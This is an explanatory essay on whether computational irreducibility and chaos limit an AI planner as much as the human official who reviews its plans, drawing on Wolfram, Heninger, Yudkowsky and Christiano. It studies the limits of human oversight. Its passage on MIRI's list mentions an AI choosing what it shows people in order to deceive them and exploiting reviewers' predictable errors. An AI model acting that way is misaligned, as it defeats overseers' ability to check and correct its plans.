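# Whether computational irreducibility limits an AI planner as much as its human reviewer

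## What computational irreducibility is and how it bears on planning

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later state with substantially less work than running it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea in the 1980s from experiments with simple programs. Irreducibility matters for planning because a planner chooses a course of action by working out where each option leads, and there is no shortcut for doing that when the outcome depends on an irreducible process.

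Suppose an AI system proposes new rules for a country's electricity market, and a human official has to approve or reject them before they take effect. Hundreds of firms will react to the rules, then to each other's reactions, and the official cannot predict the outcome. If only a full simulation can reveal what the rules will do, the AI may have run one before choosing them, or it may have guessed. It may instead have a quicker way to predict the outcome, which it could perhaps show the official.

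Here, "the planner" means the AI system, and "the reviewer" means the official or any group of people with the same job. The planner's predictive model is whatever it uses to predict a plan's consequences, such as a set of written rules, a simulator or a trained neural network.

### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's favourite example fits on a sheet of squared paper. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), together with a rule that produces the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly overhead and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is just a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. Read the eight answers as a binary number and you have the rule's name. Rule 30 is 00011110:

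| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single black cell in an endless white row. In the next row, the cell just left of the centre has 001 above it, which gives black. The centre cell has 010 above it and the cell to its right has 100, and both of those give black too. For the row after that, the triples from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, so the new cells are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Two more rounds give this (dots are white cells that the pattern has not reached):

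```
row 0    . . . . 1 . . . .
row 1    . . . 1 1 1 . . .
row 2    . . 1 1 0 0 1 . .
row 3    . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 .
row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Those four new rows took 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 24 uses of the table. Reaching row n takes n² + 2n uses, so the work grows roughly as the square of the number of rows. The centre column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. When Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column, no one had found any order in it. It had shown no repetition in a billion steps, and the results of every statistical test he tried on it were consistent with randomness.

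A small change to Rule 30 removes the difficulty. If p, q and r are the values of the left, middle and right cells above, Rule 30 sets the new cell to the remainder of p + q + r + qr after division by 2. Dropping the product qr gives Rule 150, which has a shortcut. The nth cell in the column beside Rule 150's centre is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. One million has twenty binary digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Computing it row by row would have taken about a trillion cell updates.

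### From "no shortcut" to a definition

Much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts like counting the zeros for Rule 150. For example, the formula for a single planet orbiting a star gives its position on any date without tracing the motion in between. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that such shortcuts work only when the predictor's computations are more sophisticated than the system's. A computer is also a physical system, and it cannot predict its own behaviour faster than it runs. So wherever a physical system can act as a computer, "No shortcut is possible", and the only general way to find out its behaviour is to simulate it or watch it.

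Wolfram's wording was a little softer by 2002, when he wrote in *A New Kind of Science* that there is no way to predict an irreducible system "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system does.

What counts as "almost" matters quite a bit for Rule 30. One of the prize questions asks whether finding the nth centre cell takes at least on the order of n steps; the direct method takes on the order of n². Wolfram strongly suspected that it does, but he also did not doubt that known regularities in the pattern could bring the work somewhat below n². A method that took n^1.5 steps would be consistent with his suspicion, yet it would cut the work for the millionth cell a thousandfold, which would be very useful to a planner.

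The informal definition has another weakness. Taken literally, it requires a predictor to pass through every earlier state of the process. But a program could pass through slightly altered versions of those states and repair the last one at the end. It would never visit the true states, and nobody would call it a shortcut. To deal with this, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, gave a definition that covers any computable function f on the whole numbers, where f(n) might be the state of some process after n steps. It has three parts:

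1. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing out f(1), f(2) and so on in order along the way. Let T(n) be the running time of the fastest such machine.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out other data, r₁, r₂ and so on, in order. One fixed program must be able to turn each rᵢ into f(i), at a cost that becomes negligible beside T(n)/n, the average cost of a single stage.
3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is such an approximation.

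In other words, every method takes nearly the same path, so no method is faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor. To see why, suppose we add the conversion program at each stage of any machine that computes f. This makes it an enumerating machine, which needs at least about T(n) steps. The additions take only a vanishing fraction of T(n) in total, so the original machine also needs at least about T(n) steps.

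Two features of this definition matter for planning. The definition counts steps, not seconds, so a fast computer can still finish simulating an irreducible process before the process itself finishes. Irreducibility may also depend on how one represents the problem, as it seems to in work by Reisinger and colleagues cited in the follow-up paper *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

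Zwirn and Delahaye proved what follows if a function is irreducible, but left open the problem of showing that any explicit function is. Their candidates include Rule 30, n! and the nth prime number. Wolfram conceded in 2019 that it is very hard to prove that a particular computation has no shortcut.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. It asserts that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that is not obviously simple reaches it. To predict a system in general, a predictor has to reach the outcome before the system does, and Wolfram reasons that this requires computations more sophisticated than the system's own. If the Principle is right, no such predictor exists for most of the systems people care about.

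In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that neither humans nor any AI they build can expect to "jump ahead" systematically in irreducible processes. But he also holds that every such process has infinitely many pockets of reducibility, his term for aspects of the process that someone can still predict with little computation.

The Principle is a conjecture. Wolfram grants that some aspect of it could prove invalid, though he is confident that none will. In *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Rodríguez Caballero (2020) calls it a "heuristic statement" and asks for results that would show where it holds.

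The strongest support for computational irreducibility comes from universal systems, which can carry out any computation given the right starting state. Rule 110, another of the 256 automata, is universal. Wolfram argues that no machine can always predict a universal system faster than the system runs, because the system can emulate that machine, which would then have to predict its own behavior faster than it runs. This is a good argument against a predictor that works for every starting state, but a much weaker one against a predictor that only has to handle the starting states it will encounter, because, as Wolfram notes, universality implies nothing about a particular starting state or about how long a particular result takes.

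Equally sophisticated systems can also differ in speed. Turing machines are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine with one tape needs on the order of l² steps to check whether a string of l letters is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs on the order of l, even though both can compute the same functions. So even if the Principle is true, we would have to study an electricity market itself to find out whether it has a shortcut.

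### Three costs that are easy to merge

People who argue about prediction often discuss how "complex" a process is, which can mean at least three things. Running time is the number of computing steps needed to get one prediction. Description length is the number of bits needed to write a model down in full. Checking effort is the work needed to confirm a prediction that someone else has made.

Running cost and description length can move in opposite directions. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column as a data file, which makes the comparison easy:

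| Way of finding a billionth cell | Description length | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run Rule 30 from the start | 8 bits for the rule | about 10¹⁸ cell updates |
| Look it up in the stored column | a billion bits | one look-up |
| Use the formula for the column beside Rule 150's centre | one line | reading 30 binary digits |

A thing is compressible if it has a description much shorter than itself. Rule 30's pattern is extremely compressible and, if Wolfram's suspicion is right, also irreducible. The stored column of the first billion cells, by contrast, is long to write down and gives any of those cells instantly, but it doesn't help compute the next one. The formal definition therefore requires a single machine that works for every n. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any one fixed answer simply prints it.

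The length of the shortest program that produces a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the time that program takes to run is roughly what the physicist Charles Bennett named logical depth. A record of coin flips is complex but shallow, since its shortest program just prints it. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by depth but gave the idea up because a single cell's state is one bit, which is never deep, whereas irreducibility is a property of the succession of states.

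Anyone can understand Rule 30 in a minute and still have no idea what colour the billionth cell is. Similarly, a planner could give a reviewer a complete, short and legible model, and the reviewer could still be unable to say what the plan will do.

Checking a solution can take much less work than finding it. Finding a divisor of 10,403 by hand takes a while, but checking whether 101 is one takes a single division. Similarly, a blind search for a 100-cell starting row that Rule 30 will turn into a chosen pattern after 100 steps faces 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰, while checking one candidate takes about 20,000 cell updates. If the starting row is the plan and the chosen pattern is the goal, the reviewer's job is much easier than the planner's. But not every prediction can be checked so quickly. If a planner claims without evidence that Rule 30's millionth centre cell is black, the reviewer's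 obvious recourse is to rerun the whole computation.

### Irreducibility is not chaos

Chaos is sensitivity to starting conditions. Small measurement errors grow until prediction fails for lack of precise enough information. As Wolfram stresses, an irreducible process is hard to predict even with complete information, because its steps still have to be computed.

A process can be chaotic without being computationally irreducible. One example is doubling a number between 0 and 1, dropping anything before the point, and repeating. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Anyone who has the digits can therefore find the exact result a thousand steps ahead by skipping the first thousand digits, without computing the steps in between. But someone who measured the starting number to only twenty binary digits knows nothing about the result after twenty steps, however large their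 computer.

Rule 30 started from a single black cell is hard to predict for a different reason. The starting row is known exactly, so there is no error to grow, and the only obstacle is the number of steps to compute. If the starting row is uncertain, Rule 30 has both problems, because an error in one cell spreads one cell to the right at every step. More computing power helps with irreducibility, while chaos calls for better instruments to reduce the initial error. A planner with far more computing power than its reviewer but the same instruments therefore has an advantage only with irreducibility.

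### The argument about planners and reviewers

The case that a planner cannot foresee what its reviewer cannot goes like this:

1. A planner chooses a plan by predicting its consequences.
2. The consequences of the plans that matter come out of computationally irreducible processes.
3. So the planner must either simulate each plan in full or guess.
4. If it simulates, the reviewer can look at the same simulation. If it guesses, it knows no more than the reviewer does.
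5. If the planner does know the consequences without a full simulation, it has a shortcut, and it could show the shortcut to the reviewer.
6. Either way, the planner has no foresight that the reviewer could not share.

Four views part company over this.

Those who think computational irreducibility limits the planner and the reviewer equally accept premises 1 to 4, but they deny that the shortcut in premise 5 exists for the plans that matter. On their view, neither the planner nor the reviewer knows how those plans will turn out.

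Premise 5 infers that a planner that has a shortcut can also show it. Those who think a planner can know things that its reviewer can't know reject this inference, because a trained network might contain a shortcut that no human could read. They can also object to premise 4, since a simulation is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the computing power to run it or the time to study it.

A third camp rejects premise 2 and holds that humans must be able to understand any accurate model. They argue that anything a planner predicts accurately was compressible, and that people can learn the compact description that made the prediction possible.

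The remaining view is that a reviewer can check the model's predictions without reading the model, if checking takes little enough work. This contradicts the argument's unstated assumption that a reviewer must share the planner's simulation or shortcut to judge the plan.

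## The view that the limit binds planner and reviewer equally

Wolfram argues that the planner and the reviewer are equally limited when a plan's consequences come from an irreducible process, because both have to wait for the computation to finish. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published a separate argument based on chaos, in which both run out of information however much computing power they have. Chaos supports the view that they are equally limited much better than irreducibility does.

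### Wolfram's case from equivalence

Knowing in advance how an electricity market will end up would require being, in Wolfram's phrase, "infinitely smarter" than the market. If his Principle of Computational Equivalence is right, neither an AI nor an official can be that much smarter.

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies this to AIs that run institutions such as a central bank. Such an AI may pass every test people give it, but no set of tests covers everything that could happen. Nobody will know how it responds to an earthquake unlike any before until it does. Wolfram thinks some immediate effects of a decision may be fairly easy to work out, but that nobody can be certain of the ultimate ones. Human central bankers offer no more certainty, since nobody can prove they will never do anything crazy.

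A reviewer might insist on a planner that people can predict. In *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, a 2024 interview in Reason magazine, Wolfram said that an AI restricted in this way "can't do very much". He argued that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to avoid irreducible computation, which means giving up much of what computers can do.

He also doubts that one AI could rise above the limit by improving itself. For any achievement, some other possible program exceeds it, so no system can be best at everything. For example, for any limit on running time, some Turing machine runs longer than that before it halts. This is true, but it does little to show that the limit binds planner and reviewer equally, because a planner that other programs could surpass can still be far more capable than its reviewer.

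A better argument for equality is that brains and neural networks seem to be good at the same things. In most neural networks, Wolfram notes, data passes through once from input to output, and a computation that shallow cannot be irreducible. Brains seem to specialise in shallow computation too. Both people and AIs use ordinary computers for anything deeper. (He allowed that a model could probably carry out any computation in principle if it reread its own output, and later models do write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.) On this view, the official and the AI have the same kind of tool for simulating the electricity market, though one may have more computing power than the other.

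### The pinball ceiling

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask how close a real superintelligence could come to Laplace's. They place no limit on its computing power or memory, but they assume it must obey the laws of physics, so its measurements have finite precision. In a chaotic system, the error in those measurements grows exponentially. Weather simulations, for instance, become useless after about ten days, because historical averages for the same place then give better forecasts.

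Heninger (2023) calculates how fast this happens on an idealised pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. Two balls heading for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, represent two starting positions that the player cannot distinguish.

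1. A ball that arrives a distance b off-centre strikes the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore strike at angles that differ by d / (R cos θ), which is at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves the disk at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived. This doubles the difference, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R.
3. They travel at least L before they reach another disk. By then they are at least (2L/R) × d apart.

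With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls start an atom's width apart and one then hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it.

The calculation overstates how far ahead the player can predict, because it ignores any error in the ball's velocity. Finer measurement won't help much, because at atomic scales Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting where the ball will be after eight bounces, but it would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

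Heninger and Johnson point out that in simpler chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion are predictable even when the motion itself is not. In others, the statistics can drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and then statistical forecasts fail too.

Human brains may be too chaotic to predict in detail. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) says that chaos among neurons typically ruins a detailed forecast in under a second, so even the best physically possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. If so, simulating every trader in the electricity market would not tell the planner what those traders will do next week. It also says that people are often predictable anyway, because the relevant parts of the brain aren't always chaotic and some of the chaos may have stable statistics. It treats chaos in markets as likely but unproven.

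### What a millionfold advantage buys

The pinball result is a case of a general formula. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, writes it as

T = (1/λ) × log(δ / Cε)

Here T is how far ahead a forecast stays good, ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, C is a constant, and λ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast errors grow. For the pinball table, λ is ln 5 per bounce. If we set C to 1 and δ to the 2 cm radius of a disk, an atom-sized initial error gives T = 11.9 bounces.

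The number of bounces that can be predicted grows with the logarithm of precision, so even a large gain in precision adds few bounces. A millionfold gain adds log(10⁶)/log(5), or about 8.6, whatever the starting point. A reviewer who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces, and a planner with a million times the precision can predict eleven.

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, found the same pattern in an even simpler system. He took a number, squared it, subtracted 1.9 and repeated, treating each result as an object's position in metres and each repetition as one second. With an initial error of one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ m), his forecast was off by more than half after 49 seconds. With a millionth of that error, it took 74 seconds to become that inaccurate. He also simulated three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Cutting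 the initial error from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁵ m, a precision nobody knows how to achieve, made that forecast last only 5.6 times as long, 10,394 seconds instead of 1,865.

Computing speed helps far more when the obstacle is irreducibility. If every step of a process takes the same amount of computation, a planner a million times faster than the reviewer can simulate a million times as many steps in the same time. With Rule 30, where the work grows as the square of the number of rows, the planner can still compute a thousand times as many rows.

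| Process | What the planner has a million times more of | Reviewer's reach | Planner's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball | precision | 3 bounces | 11 bounces |
| Guinn's squaring rule | precision | 49 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Rule 30 from one black cell | computing speed | row 1,000,000 | row 1,000,000,000 |
| Irreducible process with equal-cost steps | computing speed | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000,000 steps |

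So chaos limits the planner and the reviewer almost equally, but irreducibility alone does not. The Principle of Computational Equivalence doesn't change this, because it concerns which computations a system can do, not how quickly it can do them. In one of Wolfram's examples, human drivers need a simplifying rule about which side of the road to use, but cars with enough computing power could do without it, each computing a path that weaves around all the others. Wolfram adds that if humans are to stay in the loop, the world presumably has to contain enough reducibility for them to follow it, a requirement that would not apply to a planner.

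Even under chaos, "nearly equal" limits can leave an important gap between planner and reviewer. The planner in the table knows where the ball will be on bounces four to eleven, and the reviewer doesn't. Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, yet he also observes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. If the planner's only advantage is better measurements, such as pictures from a better camera, the reviewer can close the gap by asking for them.

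Guinn also expects extra computing power to bring diminishing returns even without chaos, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every move. He tested this by having the chess program Stockfish play 100 partial games against itself, then choose the next move in each after searching different numbers of positions. His benchmark was the top three moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours. Searching 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find one of these moves than searching 2²³, although it covered 128 times as many positions. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

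This is weak evidence for a ceiling. The measure counts every changed move alike, though a single one can decide a game. Guinn himself estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of games. He also reports that AlphaZero, a program built on a neural network, had decisively beaten Stockfish, so a different method was still much better even after searching harder with one method had stopped helping. AI Impacts uses chess as its example of a game in which people clearly play far below the best possible level, because the strongest program has beaten the strongest human since 1997.

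### Two impossibility proofs

Two recent papers use irreducibility and related ideas to argue that some limits apply to every AI. Both rely on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

Ganguly argues that an agent cannot work out, for every chaotic environment, how long its own forecasts will stay accurate. It would have to compare its forecasts with the truth from every starting state, at every time. He links this task to the halting problem, and to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He only sketches the proof, and he asserts the link to the halting problem without constructing it. He says the paper offers no new results about incompleteness or chaos, only their joint implications.

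If the result holds, it applies to any agent whose reasoning a computer could carry out. If human reasoning is like that, the result covers the reviewer as well as the planner, as this view requires. But it rules out only a general method for measuring how far ahead an agent can predict, one that works in every case. Heninger found the limit for one particular pinball table with three lines of algebra, and a planner could do the same and tell its reviewer when its forecast will stop being reliable. The result also allows one agent to predict much further ahead than another, as long as neither has such a general method.

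In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) try to prove that nobody can fully align an advanced AI with human values. They take any program and build an AI agent that simulates it. If the program stops, the agent gives the same output from then on. If the program never stops, the agent's outputs keep changing. A general test for whether an agent's outputs settle down would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. They infer that AI behaviour is "unpredictable, irreducible, and uncontrollable", and recommend cultivating a variety of competing AIs so that none dominates. The abstract of the journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), describes the result as a mathematical proof that misalignment is inevitable.

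The proof establishes much less than that. It assumes agents that can simulate any program for as long as it runs, which takes unlimited memory. It rules out a test that works for all such agents, but leaves open whether someone can predict a particular one. An agent can also settle down without being aligned, for example by giving the same harmful answer forever. The theorem is about predicting AIs, so one would need a similar result about electricity markets to show that a planner's knowledge of them is limited.

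### Does the argument rule out human planning too?

The case against superintelligent planning is that planning requires prediction, and much of the world is chaotic or irreducible. This argument proves too much, because it would also imply that humans cannot plan, and they plan well enough to run railways and balance power grids.

Heninger and Wolfram both reply that people plan by working with the predictable parts of the world. Heninger notes that good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. Wolfram argues more generally that science succeeded by concentrating on systems where its formulas work, and that engineers then built things out of those systems. Much of the predictability people enjoy comes from the environments they have built. Over billions of years, evolution also fitted human senses and minds to the regularities in nature.

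This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the limit now applies only to planning that goes beyond the predictable parts of the world. It then binds planner and reviewer equally only if humans have already found most of those parts, or if an AI would be no better than they are at finding the rest.

Wolfram's position suggests that humans haven't found most pockets of reducibility, since he holds that there are infinitely many and that technological progress consists largely of discovering more. But even if there are infinitely many left to find, they may not be much use for planning. One of his examples is that the leftmost cell of some pattern will always be black, which would be little help to a planner.

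Weather forecasting is a more informative example. Heninger and Johnson say that short-range forecasts have kept improving, apparently at a steady rate. They guess that the rate is steady because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. They also accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, though it could never recover the detail that chaos destroys.

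The best evidence that humans are near the limit comes from an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, which AI Impacts examines. They claim that extra skill helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed prediction fails and planners have to rely on rules of thumb. In Swedish data, doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer-term goals. Barak and Edelman conclude that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

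AI Impacts finds this unlikely. Charisma may matter more for a chief executive than for an economist, which would produce the same data. A more capable mind could also do better at the hard task of finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts takes the argument to suggest, at most, that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, not that it is close to zero.

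A capable planner would likely find some predictable parts of the world that people have missed. The view can still hold if people can use whatever the planner finds. For example, if the AI discovers a quick way to forecast how firms will respond to new electricity rules, and the official can learn it, the limit again binds them equally.

Wolfram is optimistic about such lessons. He expects AIs to learn how people learn, and to present what they know in just the right way for each person to absorb. But in the same essay he expects AIs to draw analogies that most humans could never make, and he doesn't say why these should all be teachable. The Principle of Computational Equivalence gives little support for the idea that they are. It implies that a person with enough paper and time could carry out the planner's shortcut by hand, but if the shortcut takes a billion multiplications, a reviewer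 doing one every ten seconds would need a little over 300 years. The limit binds planner and reviewer equally only if a human can use every shortcut the planner can, and neither Wolfram nor AI Impacts has shown this.

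## The view that a planner can know what its reviewer cannot

A planner can know more than its reviewer even if much of the world is irreducible. It only has to foresee one thing that decides whether a plan is good, such as blackouts in the second winter under new electricity rules, that the reviewer cannot discover before approving the plan. Several writers on AI risk expect this to be normal once AI systems are more capable than people.

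### Plans that rely on facts people lack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the view most bluntly. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is his numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. Three of them are about review:

1. The AI is better than people in whatever domain they use it. It searches options they never consider, and they can't see all the consequences of the ones it picks.
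2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. Inspecting an output therefore can't tell them whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people want help with something they can't already do, the AI has to work out something they don't know. At the very least, it knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Their own knowledge of the world then isn't enough to work out everything else those actions will do.

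Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose plans people could fully understand beforehand would have to be much weaker than humans at the task. He also thinks that no plan could both save the world and be simple enough for humans to check first.

The size and strangeness of the real world give neither the AI nor its reviewer an advantage. If an official can't foresee what new market rules will do, the AI may not be able to either, as Wolfram would expect. Yudkowsky's case for a difference between them rests on the claim that the AI must have discovered something, but he concludes too quickly from this that people can't check the plan. Someone who could never have found a divisor of 10,403 can still confirm that 101 is one. Requiring a reviewer to know all the results of a plan is also too strict, since no planner knows them all, and officials approve rules written by humans without that knowledge.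 Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the reviewer couldn't use the missing fact even after hearing it.

For example, Yudkowsky says that someone in the thirteenth century who was given a correct drawing of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. But he allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, where there is nothing left to discover. The planner's advantage over its reviewer therefore depends on how well people understand the domain. He counts human minds among the domains people understand worst, and says that people who rate an AI's work make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the planner might predict the reviewer's decision rather well.

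Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed irreducibility in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The recording, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), runs to more than four hours, including about thirteen minutes near the start on irreducibility and the limits of intelligence and about three more on irreducibility and probabilistic prediction. By MLST's summary, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because its goals may diverge from human values, while Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. According to Bill Benzon's post on his blog New Savanna, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), Wolfram returned to irreducibility throughout. Wolfram also said that he had long been used to computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than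 he is too.

The remark about computers supports much of Yudkowsky's argument on the question of foresight alone. If Wolfram's computers already outdo Wolfram, then equivalence in his sense doesn't make a planner and its reviewer equally capable. The comparison with the universe is less reassuring than it sounds, because a storm takes the same course whatever the forecaster believes, whereas MIRI warns in its list that a sufficiently aware AI can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

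### Knowledge that nobody can get at

Yudkowsky argues that a model's predictions can be good even if nobody understands them, because "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. Each failed prediction produces an error, and training adjusts the network to reduce it, whether or not anyone can understand the resulting network.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored what information remains out of people's reach in his essay *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on something they can check would also supply it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict what happens in a day may also predict what happens in a month. All other information is inaccessible. Christiano gives the example of what a person is thinking.

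In the electricity market, the official can check a model's forecast of tomorrow's price by waiting a day. The official probably can't check whether two generating firms have an unspoken understanding to hold back power, though the model might have to represent that understanding to get the price right. Because the official can score only the price forecasts, they can't easily train the model to report truthfully on the firms.

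Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a cleaner example, a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that accurately predicts their positions many days ahead. Anyone can check the predictions against the sky. But people can't tell from the network's accuracy whether it contains something like Newton's laws or a different shortcut, and they still don't have a theory they could use to build a rocket.

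This directly challenges the claim that a planner with a shortcut could show it to its reviewer. The planet-watchers own the network and can copy every number in it, but they still can't say how it works. The planner may also be unable to explain its shortcut, because a network can use one without being able to describe it.

Christiano described the practical difficulty in an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they refuse every plan they don't understand, they avoid the bad ones but permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

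### How close people are to the limit

This would matter little if people already predicted about as well as anything can. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, examines an argument that they do. Its proponents, like Guinn, expect diminishing returns because the possibilities multiply so fast. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that this doesn't imply humans are close to them.

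He treats expertise as the ability to predict which action will best serve one's goals, and thinks AI could improve on people in two parts of it, simulation and pattern recognition. One of his examples of human expertise, from the psychologist Gary Klein, shows that people can recognise a pattern before they can explain it. A fire lieutenant was fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water was having little effect, and something felt wrong, so he ordered his crew out. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception.

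The lieutenant made the right decision, but he couldn't have given a reviewer a good reason for it at the time. In a later interview, he could say what had bothered him. The room was much too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that hot should have been loud, yet this one was quiet. So at least some knowledge of this kind can be put into words afterwards. That helps the next crew, but it would have come too late for a reviewer who had to approve the order.

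### Running the simulation first

The simplest way for a planner to learn the outcome of an irreducible process is to simulate it faster than it happens.

Suppose the AI has a simulator that can run a year of electricity trading in six hours. With 10,000 machines, it can test 10,000 versions of the trading rules in that time and propose the best. An official with one such machine could rerun the winning version overnight, but would need almost seven years to rerun them all. The official could confirm that the plan works in the simulator, but not that it is the best of the 10,000. If the official's machine were a thousand times slower, even one run would take 250 days, so simulating the plan would save little time over adopting it and observing the results for a year.

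*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, makes the same point about a similar argument by the technologist Ramez Naam. Naam had argued that many real problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a very capable AI couldn't pull far ahead. The essay replies that complexity theory deliberately leaves out the hardware and the quality of the code, which can make a difference of several orders of magnitude.

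An exact answer is often unnecessary, too. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 people had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A planner looking for good market rules, rather than the best ones, is in a similar position.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also addresses the idea that humans must be able to understand anything an AI can, since both can in principle carry out any computation. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation too, but no such ant exists, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. An official with a full printout of the simulation is a bit like this ant. If 300 firms each make one offer an hour, a year of trading produces 2.6 million offers, and reading them at one per second would take a month without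 sleep.

A summary would be far shorter, but the official would have to trust it unless there were a way to check the result without repeating the run.

A simulation that runs ahead of the world has to be simpler than the world. A planner can't simulate every trader, power line and passing cloud in full detail faster than events unfold, especially when its own computers are part of the system. It learns exactly what will happen in its model, but how well that predicts the market depends on how good the model is.

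### Paying for the computation in advance

A planner can also compute answers long before anyone asks for them and store the results. Wolfram's file of Rule 30's centre column, for example, contains a billion cells. Chess endgame tablebases are a much more useful example, because they give the result of perfect play from every position with only a few pieces left.

A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from the end of the game:

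1. List every legal position with a given set of pieces, and note whose turn it is.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add no new marks. Whatever remains is a draw.

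Captures and pawn promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the program finishes the tables for those sets first. The rounds also show how long each win takes, since a position marked in a later round is further from mate.

All this fits in a short program that a chess player with some knowledge of programming could follow. Its output is enormous. There are about 424 trillion legal positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The Syzygy tables, which covered all of them by 2018, take up about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. The Lomonosov tables, from a team at Moscow State University, also store the number of moves to mate and need about 140 terabytes. The longest forced win they contain takes 549 moves, with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. (This ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture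 or a pawn move.)

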